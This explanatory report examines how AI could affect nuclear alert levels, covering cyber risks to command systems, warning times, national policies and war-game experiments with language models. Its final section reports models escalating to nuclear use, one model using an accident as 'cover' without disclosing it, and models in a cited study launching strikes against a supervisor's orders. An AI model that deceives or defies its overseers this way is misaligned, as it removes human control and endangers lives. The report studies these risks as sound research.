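Missiles that survive an attack are useful only if somebody can order their launch. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the hardest to assess. AI could help an intruder find software flaws and then disable a warning system or delay a launch order. Even a delay might help an attacker that needed more time to hunt for launchers.

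A government with this fear might delegate the authority to fire. Bracken describes a more extreme arrangement called negative control, in which a missile unit fires unless it receives a coded signal at set intervals, such as every two hours, so a broken radio could start a nuclear war. Rivals would probably not see such changes and would therefore find them hard to match, but they would still face the extra risk.

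A successful cyber attack would be difficult. A state's nuclear networks are probably among its best protected, and an intruder would have to stay hidden in them for a long time without being able to test its software on the real target. The American system also has a lot of redundancy. Lalwani counted more than 150 component systems, while the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, estimates more than 250. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed.

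New technology can also make nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) more resilient. Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing a few large warning and communications satellites with thousands of small ones, which an enemy could not easily shoot down. AI could also help defenders find software flaws before an intruder does.

Even a failed cyber attack could raise alert levels. A government that found an intruder in its launch network during a crisis would struggle to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to cut communications, and would have good reason to assume the latter.

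### Does AI give leaders more time or less?

Hypersonic gliders threaten decision time more than AI does, because they fly low enough to evade radar for longer. AI cannot directly shorten the half hour between launch and impact, since it does not make missiles fly faster. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a Russian glider aimed at American silos could leave the president two minutes after radar confirmation, compared with 14 for an ordinary warhead. They suggest that the United States might then accept two different satellite signals in place of radar confirmation.

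AI could reduce the warning a state gets before a rival launches. Planning a strike on moving targets used to take days, and a rival might have noticed the preparations. If software can update the target list continuously, an attacker could be ready to strike at almost any moment. A defender that used to count on a few days' notice might then feel it had to be ready all the time too.

Once missiles are in the air, AI could give leaders more time by helping officers judge a warning faster. In the fault-tree model of Barrett and colleagues, about 1% of alarms are still unexplained when a 16-minute decision time runs out. If AI halved the average time needed to explain an alarm, that share would fall to about 0.01%. Even if the new system produced ten times as many false alarms, fewer would remain unexplained than before. But if decision time also halved, the share would return to about 1%.

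The benefit depends on AI being able to explain the difficult alarms. Suppose, as before, that 10% of alarms are hard and take an average of 12.5 minutes to explain. If AI halves the time for the easy alarms but doesn't speed up the hard ones, the share still unexplained at 16 minutes falls only from 2.9% to 2.8%. Software trained on past false alarms should be good at recognising familiar ones, such as the 1983 Soviet satellite alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. It may be less useful with something new, and no training data includes a real nuclear attack.

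AI could also create false alarms. An article in Foreign Affairs argues that humans should keep control of early warning until engineers can stop AI systems from inventing facts or mistaking fake signals for real ones. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. A system that combined every feed into a single confident assessment might also hide mismatches like the one between screens that revealed the June 1980 alarm was false. Zatsepina (2026) adds in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that AI can make nuclear decisions more opaque, so leaders might not know why the software reached its conclusion.

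Requiring a person to approve every launch would not fully remove the risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, interviewed 32 experts and reports a concern that keeping a "human in the loop" may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can corrupt the information that person relies on (NTI 2025). Automation could also give leaders more time, so the Irregular Warfare Center overstates the problem when it claims that every structural trend in military AI works against preserving time for verification. But a government might use the minutes it saves to plan a faster launch.

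The states with the weakest nuclear forces may take the greatest risks with automation. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a government fears for its ability to retaliate, the more it will be drawn to risky forms of automation. If they are right, better tracking of a rival's forces could lead that rival to automate its warning or launch procedures, which would make a mistaken launch more likely.

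### Not knowing what a rival's AI can do

A government cannot easily tell how good its rival's tracking is. During the Cold War, governments could count missile silos in satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what its software can find. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States could, without a rival noticing, greatly improve its analysis of data it already collects. Filling an ocean with sensors, by contrast, would be hard to hide.

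A small doubt can have a large effect on readiness. In the launcher example, a government that wants at least 20 launchers to survive needs to disperse only 18 if the rival can hit 10% of those that disperse. If the government also sees a small chance that the rival can hit 70%, and wants 20 to survive in that case too, it has to disperse 60. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related point that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, can affect the risks states take in adding AI to nuclear forces.

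The same uncertainty should make the rival more cautious. If it attacks expecting to hit 70% of the dispersed launchers but hits only 10%, it will face retaliation from 56 launchers instead of 20. It can't rule this out because it can't test a disarming strike in advance. The Modern War Institute similarly suggests that uncertainty could encourage arms races while reducing the temptation to strike first. Both sides could then stay on high alert for long periods without either wanting to attack, and the main danger would be an accident or a false alarm.

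### Fear of a decisive lead

Some governments may worry less about any particular use of AI than about a rival gaining an overwhelming advantage from it. The usual fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. Its owner might speed up research enough to overpower everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers and explains that a state that expected such an outcome would have a reason to attack before its rival got there.

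In Pimpale's scenario for the 2030s, a state could turn its lead in AI into a nuclear advantage by using AI to design and build cheap surveillance satellites, more accurate missiles and up to 100,000 space-based interceptors. This might take two to five years once its AI lead was large enough. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) repeats the warning that a large lead could undo mutual deterrence. However, the factories and rocket launches needed for such a buildup would be hard to miss, and the lagging state could use the time to expand its arsenal or keep its forces on higher alert.

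If AI progress were much faster, the lagging state would have fewer options. Winter-Levy said the danger depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. New submarines take many years to build, but a state can disperse its launchers in hours or days. In a sudden scare, raising readiness might be the only response it could make in time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping such a race in check through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert action or cyber attacks, then strike data centres if those failed. Because each state would expect this,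 no state would try to gain sole control.

The scheme could itself lead to nuclear alerts. A state about to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would have to expect retaliation, so it might ready its own nuclear forces first. The victim of a cyber attack on a data centre could mistake it for an attack on NC3, especially if the armed forces used the same networks. The scheme also requires rivals to know when a project has become dangerous. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft confirmed it by collecting radioactive particles. The Modern War Institute doubts there will be similar evidence when a state achieves superintelligence. A government could therefore act too late, or threaten a project that was far from success.

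Fear of a decisive lead also changes the incentives in the alert game, where a state that trusts its rival does best by staying at low readiness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. A state's payoff is 4 if it races alone and 3 if neither state races, so it should race even if it is sure its rival will not, and reassurance would do little good. They reject this model because racing would also expose the winner to serious risks, including loss of control over the AI.

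Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that an AI lead would let a state dominate a rival that could still retaliate. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic power of North Korea but have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union. A preventive war over AI is therefore less rational, but governments could still raise their readiness out of exaggerated fear.

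### How one technology could raise several alerts

AI could raise readiness in several states at once because they would face the same technology at about the same time. China and Russia might each disperse more launchers in response to AI-assisted American tracking, without reacting to the other's alert. The effect would vary by country. The United States has no road-mobile nuclear missiles, so it has more reason to worry about its satellites, its command networks and a Chinese lead in AI.

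AI could also strengthen matching, because a state can react only to an alert it notices. In 1962 the news that American forces had gone to DEFCON 2 probably took two days to reach Moscow. AI that monitored missile bases continuously might report a change within minutes, and might pick up small precautions a rival would once have missed. Other countries could see these changes too, and Bracken expects that a full dispersal of mobile missiles could set off "ripple alerts" outside the region where it began.

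In Richardson's equations, the two effects together can raise readiness by more than the sum of their separate increases. In the earlier example, a stronger common cause and stronger matching each raised readiness from 5 to 7 on its own. With both changes, readiness settles at 1.4/(0.5 − 0.357), or about 9.8, compared with 9 if the two increases were simply added.

Better surveillance could also calm a crisis. A government that can see its rival's launchers still in garrison has less reason to fear an attack. Fetter and Sankaran note that closer observation makes nuclear forces more predictable and surprises less likely. If each side quickly noticed the other standing down, both could lower their alert levels sooner. But AI would have to show fairly reliably both where launchers were and why they had moved.

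## Has AI changed any state's nuclear posture so far?

AI has not clearly changed any state's nuclear posture so far. The governments behind the most recent known nuclear signals gave reasons other than AI. Putin blamed sanctions and NATO's statements for the "special" duty order of 2022, and Trump announced the submarine movements of August 2025 in response to Medvedev. AI is already part of some nuclear command systems, and Chinese and American analysts often write that it could make nuclear forces easier to destroy. But the evidence that this worry has led any government to make its weapons readier to fire is indirect and fairly weak.

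Satellites would probably reveal a large dispersal of launchers or bombers, but not new software in a warning centre or a secret delegation of launch authority. A small alert could also stay secret for decades, as the Soviet one of September 1962 did. Motives are even harder to establish. A government that blamed AI for an alert would be admitting that it thought a rival could find its missiles, though it might accept that embarrassment to make the rival look reckless.

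### AI in American nuclear systems

The United States has published far more than any other country about AI in its nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting that February of more than 60 people from government, industry and research, who assumed that AI was already in parts of NC3. The participants listed eight kinds of use, including simulating nuclear explosions, predicting when equipment will fail, routing messages, drafting war plans, analysing data from warning sensors and advising the president. They thought research uses might carry less risk and advice to leaders could carry extreme risk. One panellist worried about losing the delay that comes from slow conversations between diplomats, which can give a crisis time to cool.

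Most of the uses that American agencies describe openly are at the safer end of that list. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed official documents and technical, media and industry reports. The agency that maintains American warheads has a strategy for using AI to design, manufacture and monitor them. Saalman also lists diagnostics for the air force's nuclear communications equipment and maintenance of B-52 bombers among the areas where AI is or may be in use.

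In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to use it in the nuclear systems themselves. This suggests that most of the more sensitive uses he could discuss publicly had not yet begun. Those uses would not necessarily change the US alert posture, because missiles in silos can already launch within minutes. Faster analysis would mainly affect how well leaders use the time they have to decide.

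Some American analysts have proposed changing US nuclear forces because of AI. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could make missile submarines easier to find. It suggested exploring land-based missiles on mobile launchers as a supplement. Few institutions this close to a nuclear programme have named AI as a reason to change posture. The United States still has no such missiles.

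### AI in Chinese and Russian nuclear systems

China publishes much less, so Saalman relied heavily on trade publications, academic papers and press reports. A state-owned missile company began work in 2015 on software that recognises targets and combines data from several radars. The Chinese air force's early-warning academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders, which would directly help to detect an attack. In 2020 the armed forces reportedly ordered an AI platform for early warning of cyber attacks.

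For many Chinese weapons, Saalman can say only that AI would be useful or may be present. It could help the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, recognise moving ships, and it might help bomber crews interpret data from several sensors. Her survey is therefore better evidence of Chinese interest in military AI than of AI in China's launch procedures.

Outsiders know even less about Russia. Su and colleagues cite Western studies which found that Russian experts broadly agree on keeping people at the centre of decisions about nuclear use, and that Russian military thinking for the near term seems consistent with this. The Soviet satellite system that produced the false alarm of September 1983 was already partly automated.

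### Promises of human control

The best-known official statement on AI and nuclear weapons dates from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima. They agreed on the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments had held their first official talks on AI that May but produced no joint statement. The United States had reportedly wanted to discuss managing competition, while China wanted relief from American limits on technology exports.

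In an arms control white paper of November 2025, China went back to vaguer language. It called for human control of "relevant weapons systems", much as it had in 2021, and did not single out nuclear ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that China has dropped its 2024 commitment, since a nuclear missile is presumably a relevant weapon, but it leaves other governments less sure what China has promised.

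The American commitment is broader in one respect. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could extend the promise to warning systems, where an error might do damage before the president was consulted. The Trump administration did not publish a posture review in 2025. Saalman judges that the 2022 policy may therefore be open to change, although nobody had explicitly overturned it by February 2026 and Cotton had repeated it to the Senate.

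The Blueprint for Action, which 63 countries endorsed at a 2024 summit on military AI, also calls for human control over nuclear decisions. China and India did not endorse it. The table summarises each nuclear-armed state's position.

| State | Official position on AI and nuclear use |
|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" (2022); joint statement with China (2024); endorsed the Blueprint |
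| China | Human control over nuclear use (2024); over "relevant weapons systems" (2025) |
| United Kingdom and France | Joint paper with the United States on responsible nuclear practices (2022); endorsed the Blueprint |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the Blueprint |
| Russia, India, Israel and North Korea | No clear official position, according to Su and colleagues in October 2025 |

These commitments cover who decides to fire but do not limit how ready the weapons are. A government could keep them all while using AI to hunt for a rival's launchers, or while raising its own alert because AI had detected unusual activity at a missile base. The governments also have not agreed on what human control means, so an officer who has three minutes to approve a computer's assessment still technically counts as being in control.

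### China's move towards launch on warning

China is the state whose nuclear posture AI is most likely to have affected indirectly. For decades it planned to ride out a nuclear attack and then retaliate, but it now seems to be developing a launch-on-warning option. That requires sensors to detect the attack, a fast way to pass on the order, and missiles with their warheads already fitted.

The evidence on sensors is fairly good. According to a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, China is thought to be building a network of warning satellites and long-range radars, as well as radars to spot stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. The study also concludes that a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. Skipping the regional commands would save time.

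There is less evidence that the warheads are ready. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), a survey in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimates that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. But the survey could match the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning some to a significant number of China's new missile silos. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's December 2025 report, writes that the total stayed in the "low 600s" through 2024 but remained on course to pass 1,000.

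Chinese sources confirm parts of this. In the November 2025 white paper, the government listed early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities it was building, while repeating that China would never use nuclear weapons first. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the missile force, went further in 2020, writing that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. His claim is hard to reconcile with warheads in storage, unless he meant a small part of the force or the force once it was already on alert.

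China can describe launch on warning as retaliation, so it does not have to give up its promise of no first use. But if the warning were false, China would have fired first without intending to.

### What Chinese experts write about AI

Chinese specialists worry that AI could weaken their country's second-strike capability. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could upset the nuclear balance by making retaliation less credible, even if it could not destroy every missile. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased concern in both China and Russia, and that leaders might come under greater pressure to strike first. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reports that Chinese analysts also see the use of AI in US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a threat to China's ability to retaliate.

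According to Saalman's summary, Chen and Zhu proposed that a threatened state could strengthen its silos, attack the enemy's sensors, or deceive the software that analyses the sensors' data. The summary does not list launch on warning among their remedies. Chen and Zhu also thought AI could help to verify disarmament and improve reconnaissance, which could give mutually distrustful governments more credible information. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University similarly suggested in 2022 that more reliable warning could reduce the risk of misjudgement.

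These writings are only modest evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Most of the writers are academics, and Saalman points out that they draw heavily on Western research. An American article about AI and mobile missiles might lead to a Chinese article about the same danger, which American analysts then cite as a sign of Chinese fear. The fear may still be real, but several such articles are not independent reports of it.

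### Would China have done this without AI?

China would probably have raised its nuclear readiness even without AI, because it had other strong reasons to do so. The simplest explanation is its new missile silos, which an attacker can find without AI. If China wants the missiles in those silos to survive a first strike by accurate American warheads, it has to harden the silos, build more of them than the attacker can hit, or launch the missiles before the warheads arrive.

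AI could still have influenced the decision to build the silos. A government that expected its mobile launchers to become easier to find might decide to rely less on hiding them. But silos also have advantages unrelated to AI. They cost little to run, and an attacker has to use warheads on each one, including any that are empty.

American missile defence gives China another reason to launch before an incoming attack lands. If China had 100 single-warhead missiles and only 10 survived an attack, the 44 American interceptors would probably stop nearly all of those 10, on Pimpale's figures. If China launched all 100 before the attack landed, the interceptors would stop about 24 and the other 76 would get through. Chinese governments objected to missile defence long before software could search satellite images for launchers.

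Precise conventional weapons probably matter too, because an American president might be more willing to use them against Chinese nuclear forces than to order a nuclear strike. China's interest in radars that detect stealth aircraft and cruise missiles is consistent with this concern, although both can also carry nuclear weapons.

China may also be catching up with the other large nuclear powers. The United States has had the option of firing under attack since the 1970s, and Russia has a similar one. If Chinese leaders adopted this option because their rivals had it, China would be matching its rivals' standing postures, though slowly.

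Su and colleagues write that emerging technologies such as AI are a large part of why nearly all nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. But a new missile need not be on higher alert than the one it replaces. They also discuss the warning systems that launch on warning requires, and write that AI "has not yet been directly associated with these efforts".

Higher readiness could also lead a state to adopt AI. A state that plans to fire within minutes has to combine data from many sensors very quickly, and it may worry more about missing a stealthy attack than about a false alarm. Both are reasons to use AI. China, for example, might choose launch on warning for reasons unrelated to AI, then add AI to its warning system as a result. An outsider would see the two changes together and could easily conclude that AI had caused the higher readiness.

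AI looks like a secondary reason at most. A Chinese planning document that linked the silos or the warning system to fears about tracking would be stronger evidence that AI played a role, but no such document is public.

### Russia's scattered bombers

AI cannot explain Russia's everyday posture, because Russian missiles were ready to launch within minutes decades before machine learning had much military use. Russia dispersed many of its strategic bombers in 2025, the year Ukrainian drones attacked them, and this is the nearest thing to a physical effect of AI on its posture. Su and colleagues describe the drones that Ukraine used in 2024 and 2025 as AI-guided, with software that helped them recognise targets and navigate in contested areas. They cite a Kyiv Post report that Ukraine used an aviation museum to train the AI for one operation.

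If Russia moved the bombers because of the drones, AI contributed to the dispersal of nuclear-capable aircraft, but probably only a little. Bombers parked in the open are easy to find, and drones with human pilots would have been a good reason to move them. The dispersal also made the aircraft safer from attack, but no one has shown that it made them readier to fire.

The drones also damaged Russian early-warning radars. That damage could matter more, because a government that loses its radars must either act on satellite data alone or risk not firing in time. There is no public evidence that Russia changed its rules.

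Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. It now claims a right to use nuclear weapons against aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one. The war in Ukraine is enough to explain that change without AI, and the doctrine describes when Russia might use its weapons rather than how ready it keeps them.

### India and Pakistan

According to Su and colleagues, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance during the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But Pakistan had so little time because the missile was fast and the distance short, so a BrahMos without AI would have left it no more time.

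India's readiness may be rising for similar reasons. It has begun to keep some missiles in sealed canisters, which would let crews fit warheads in advance, and it has reportedly negotiated to buy a long-range warning radar from Russia. Some analysts see these as steps towards launch on warning, though neither depends on AI.

### The Chinese ship

In 2026 an AI error led to a military operation, though not a nuclear one. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation published on 18 September. That spring, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked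 more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Its familiar format apparently made it look like any other report. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it found that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had no single standard for checking AI-generated material.

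CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One of the four said the report had "almost started a war". In the passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), CNN itself says only that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked an armed conflict.

Neither Schuler nor the reprinted passages mention any change in American or Chinese nuclear readiness. There is also no sign that China knew about the planned boarding at the time, so it had nothing to respond to. If the operation had gone ahead, China would have seen one of its ships seized, apparently without provocation, and would have had to guess whether the Americans had made a mistake or invented a pretext.

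The error resembles the false alarms of the Cold War, but it was harder to spot. In June 1980, mismatched screens made officers suspicious. This time the AI had already merged its sources into a single conclusion, and officials found the mistake only when they went back to the underlying intelligence. They had enough time to do that before anyone boarded the ship, whereas officers at a missile warning centre would have only minutes.

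## What do war games and experiments with AI show?

None of the main experiments has directly tested whether AI makes rival states raise their nuclear alerts together. In the closest ones, researchers put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary states and record how far the models escalate. In others, researchers ask models for advice, or ask people how they would respond to a threat from an automated system. The models often responded to escalation by escalating further, but the rules of the games probably explain part of this pattern.

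### How models played nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed.

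The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The two mildest nuclear steps were announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" and moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, which is much like dispersal. Raising the alert level was not a separate option.

In 20 of the 21 games, both sides took at least the mildest nuclear step, and in 20 games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. There were three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two began as lesser moves by GPT-5.2 that the simulation's random accidents escalated.

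Nuclear moves seldom made the other side retreat. The opponent lowered its level of escalation after 25% of 268 such moves. It did so less often after the use of tactical weapons, a figure Payne gives as 18% in one place and 14% in another. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of their choices.

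Payne concludes that nuclear threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because an opponent that did not retreat may have kept its level unchanged rather than raised it. Opponents lowered their level 25% of the time after nuclear moves, but the figures don't include the rate after ordinary moves. If the two rates were the same, the nuclear moves made no difference to whether opponents backed down.

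The rules of Payne's game also rewarded escalation. Territory went to whichever side had escalated further that turn, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A model that learned from earlier turns therefore had good reason to escalate further than its rival, whether or not it assessed its rival as a threat. In the alert game, by contrast, each state does best when both stay at low readiness.

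Both players also faced the same crisis, so similar moves don't necessarily show that they were matching each other. In one scenario, the players read that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. If both sides then escalated, they may have been reacting to the briefing rather than to each other.

Games that used the same scenario with different players give limited evidence about whether models escalate in response to each other. In a dispute that tested each leader's alliances, the game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond the mildest nuclear step. The players clearly mattered, but two aggressive models might both escalate without responding much to each other. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in this scenario,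 the escalation was one-sided, as in most of the Cold War alerts. By turn 13, Claude had ordered a limited nuclear strike, while GPT-5.2 was still at the mildest nuclear step and promising "appropriate measures".

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all its games with a deadline. The games with a deadline also involved different crises, so the deadline's effect is hard to isolate. The deadlines marked the point after which the losing side could not recover, so they had little in common with a short decision time. They were closer to a situation in which a state fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

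Models that recognised an escalatory spiral did not reliably de-escalate. In one game, Claude reasoned that "both sides may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive" and chose to de-escalate. In another, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched several nuclear strikes. Accidents made the problem worse, because only the side that had one knew it was unintended. One model reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, and did not explain that it was unintended.

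### Different models, different answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested AI models with single questions instead of games. They started with 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on crisis escalation, and turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. They gave every prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers.

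In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. These options come from the hostility levels in the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, but they leave out displays of force, the category that includes nuclear alerts. A model therefore could not recommend raising readiness without also recommending a threat. There was also no rival to respond to the model's recommendation.

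The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

This looks very different from Payne's games, almost all of which included nuclear use. Part of the gap comes from the number of choices in each game. His games averaged about 31 across both players, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use per choice would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of them. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the newer versions of some models, or the way one escalation leads to another in a long game.

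The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. Its answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The advice also depended on which state received it. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But an American analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move could get an alarming answer about three times as often as a North Korean analyst asking about the United States. Such an answer might give the United States a reason to raise its alert level before North Korea had done anything.

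Wording had a smaller effect. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models. The language a model reasons in may matter more. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

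### What earlier experiments found

Concern about machines in war games long predates chatbots. According to a history by John Emery, when the US military replaced some human players with computer models in early war games, play became more "rational" but nuclear use became more common.

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia. The human players chose how much their weapons could do without human approval, and used those choices to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. Giving weapons more autonomy resembles raising an alert, because it makes a force quicker to fire. But a single game can show only that such escalation is possible, and provides little evidence of how likely it is.

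Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, were among the first to put language models in charge of whole states. On each of 14 simulated days, the models chose actions for eight invented nations from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. Military capacity rose for every model in every scenario, including one that began without a crisis, which the team calls an arms-race dynamic.

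However, the same model ran all eight nations in each simulation. If it tended to buy weapons whatever the others did, all eight would arm together because they shared a model, not because they were reacting to one another. There are also some signs of real reactions. When GPT-3.5 played a nation called Red, its stated reason for building up its forces and launching a full nuclear attack was a rival's new nuclear weapons. Still, the arms buildups are changes in military capacity, which is not the same as readiness.

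Models with safety training rarely used nuclear weapons. Claude 2 and the standard version of GPT-4 never did, while a version of GPT-4 without such training did in about 7% of its actions. Later models are not clearly safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

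*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how AI models and 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same crisis, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. After the first move, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Some teams, chosen at random, then learned that China wanted to escalate, and others that it wanted to keep the status quo.

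China's stance affected the choices of the experts and all three models. This is fairly good evidence that players react to a rival's behaviour, because the rest of the crisis was the same. But the game had no nuclear options, and the nearest thing to an alert was calling up reserves, which GPT-3.5 did more often than the experts.

The results of this study were more mixed than Payne suggests in describing the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. When the models simulated a discussion among advisers before choosing actions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

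The simulated discussions were poor substitutes for real ones. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they chose. One dissenting adviser can matter a great deal in a real crisis, as the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe did in 1983.

### Would automation make a nuclear threat work?

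A government might deliberately hand some control to a machine because doing so could make its threats easier to believe. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this on people in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone first read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat that either left the decision to Putin or said an AI system would launch automatically.

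They ran the experiment three times, with different results:

- Among 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 11% to 20%.
- A second survey of about 1,060 people used less dramatic wording. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it had no statistically significant effect on willingness to defy it.
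- Among 117 members of parliament, automation did not make the threat noticeably more believable. They were still about nine percentage points less likely to support defying it.

The members of parliament matter most, since they are closer to real decisions. They may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more cautious. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that they might have found it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down.

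The temptation to automate therefore seems real but modest. In the experiment, British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, probably by revealing details it would rather keep secret. It would also risk an accidental launch, which the public (though not the members of parliament) thought more likely with automation.

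Explicit nuclear threats of both kinds also made the public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. The same threat could therefore make a rival back down at first but build up its military later. The surveys included no question about raising Britain's own nuclear alert level. A British government could send a second missile submarine to sea even if it decided not to attack Russian forces in Estonia.

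### How much carries over to real governments?

Language models do not command nuclear forces, so their choices in these games are at most a guide to the advice they might give. That advice could still affect an alert if officers used a model to interpret a rival's movements or draft options. Jensen and colleagues found that answers varied from run to run, and this is probably the result most likely to hold in real use. An officer who asked once and got a frightening answer would not know that asking again might produce a calm one.

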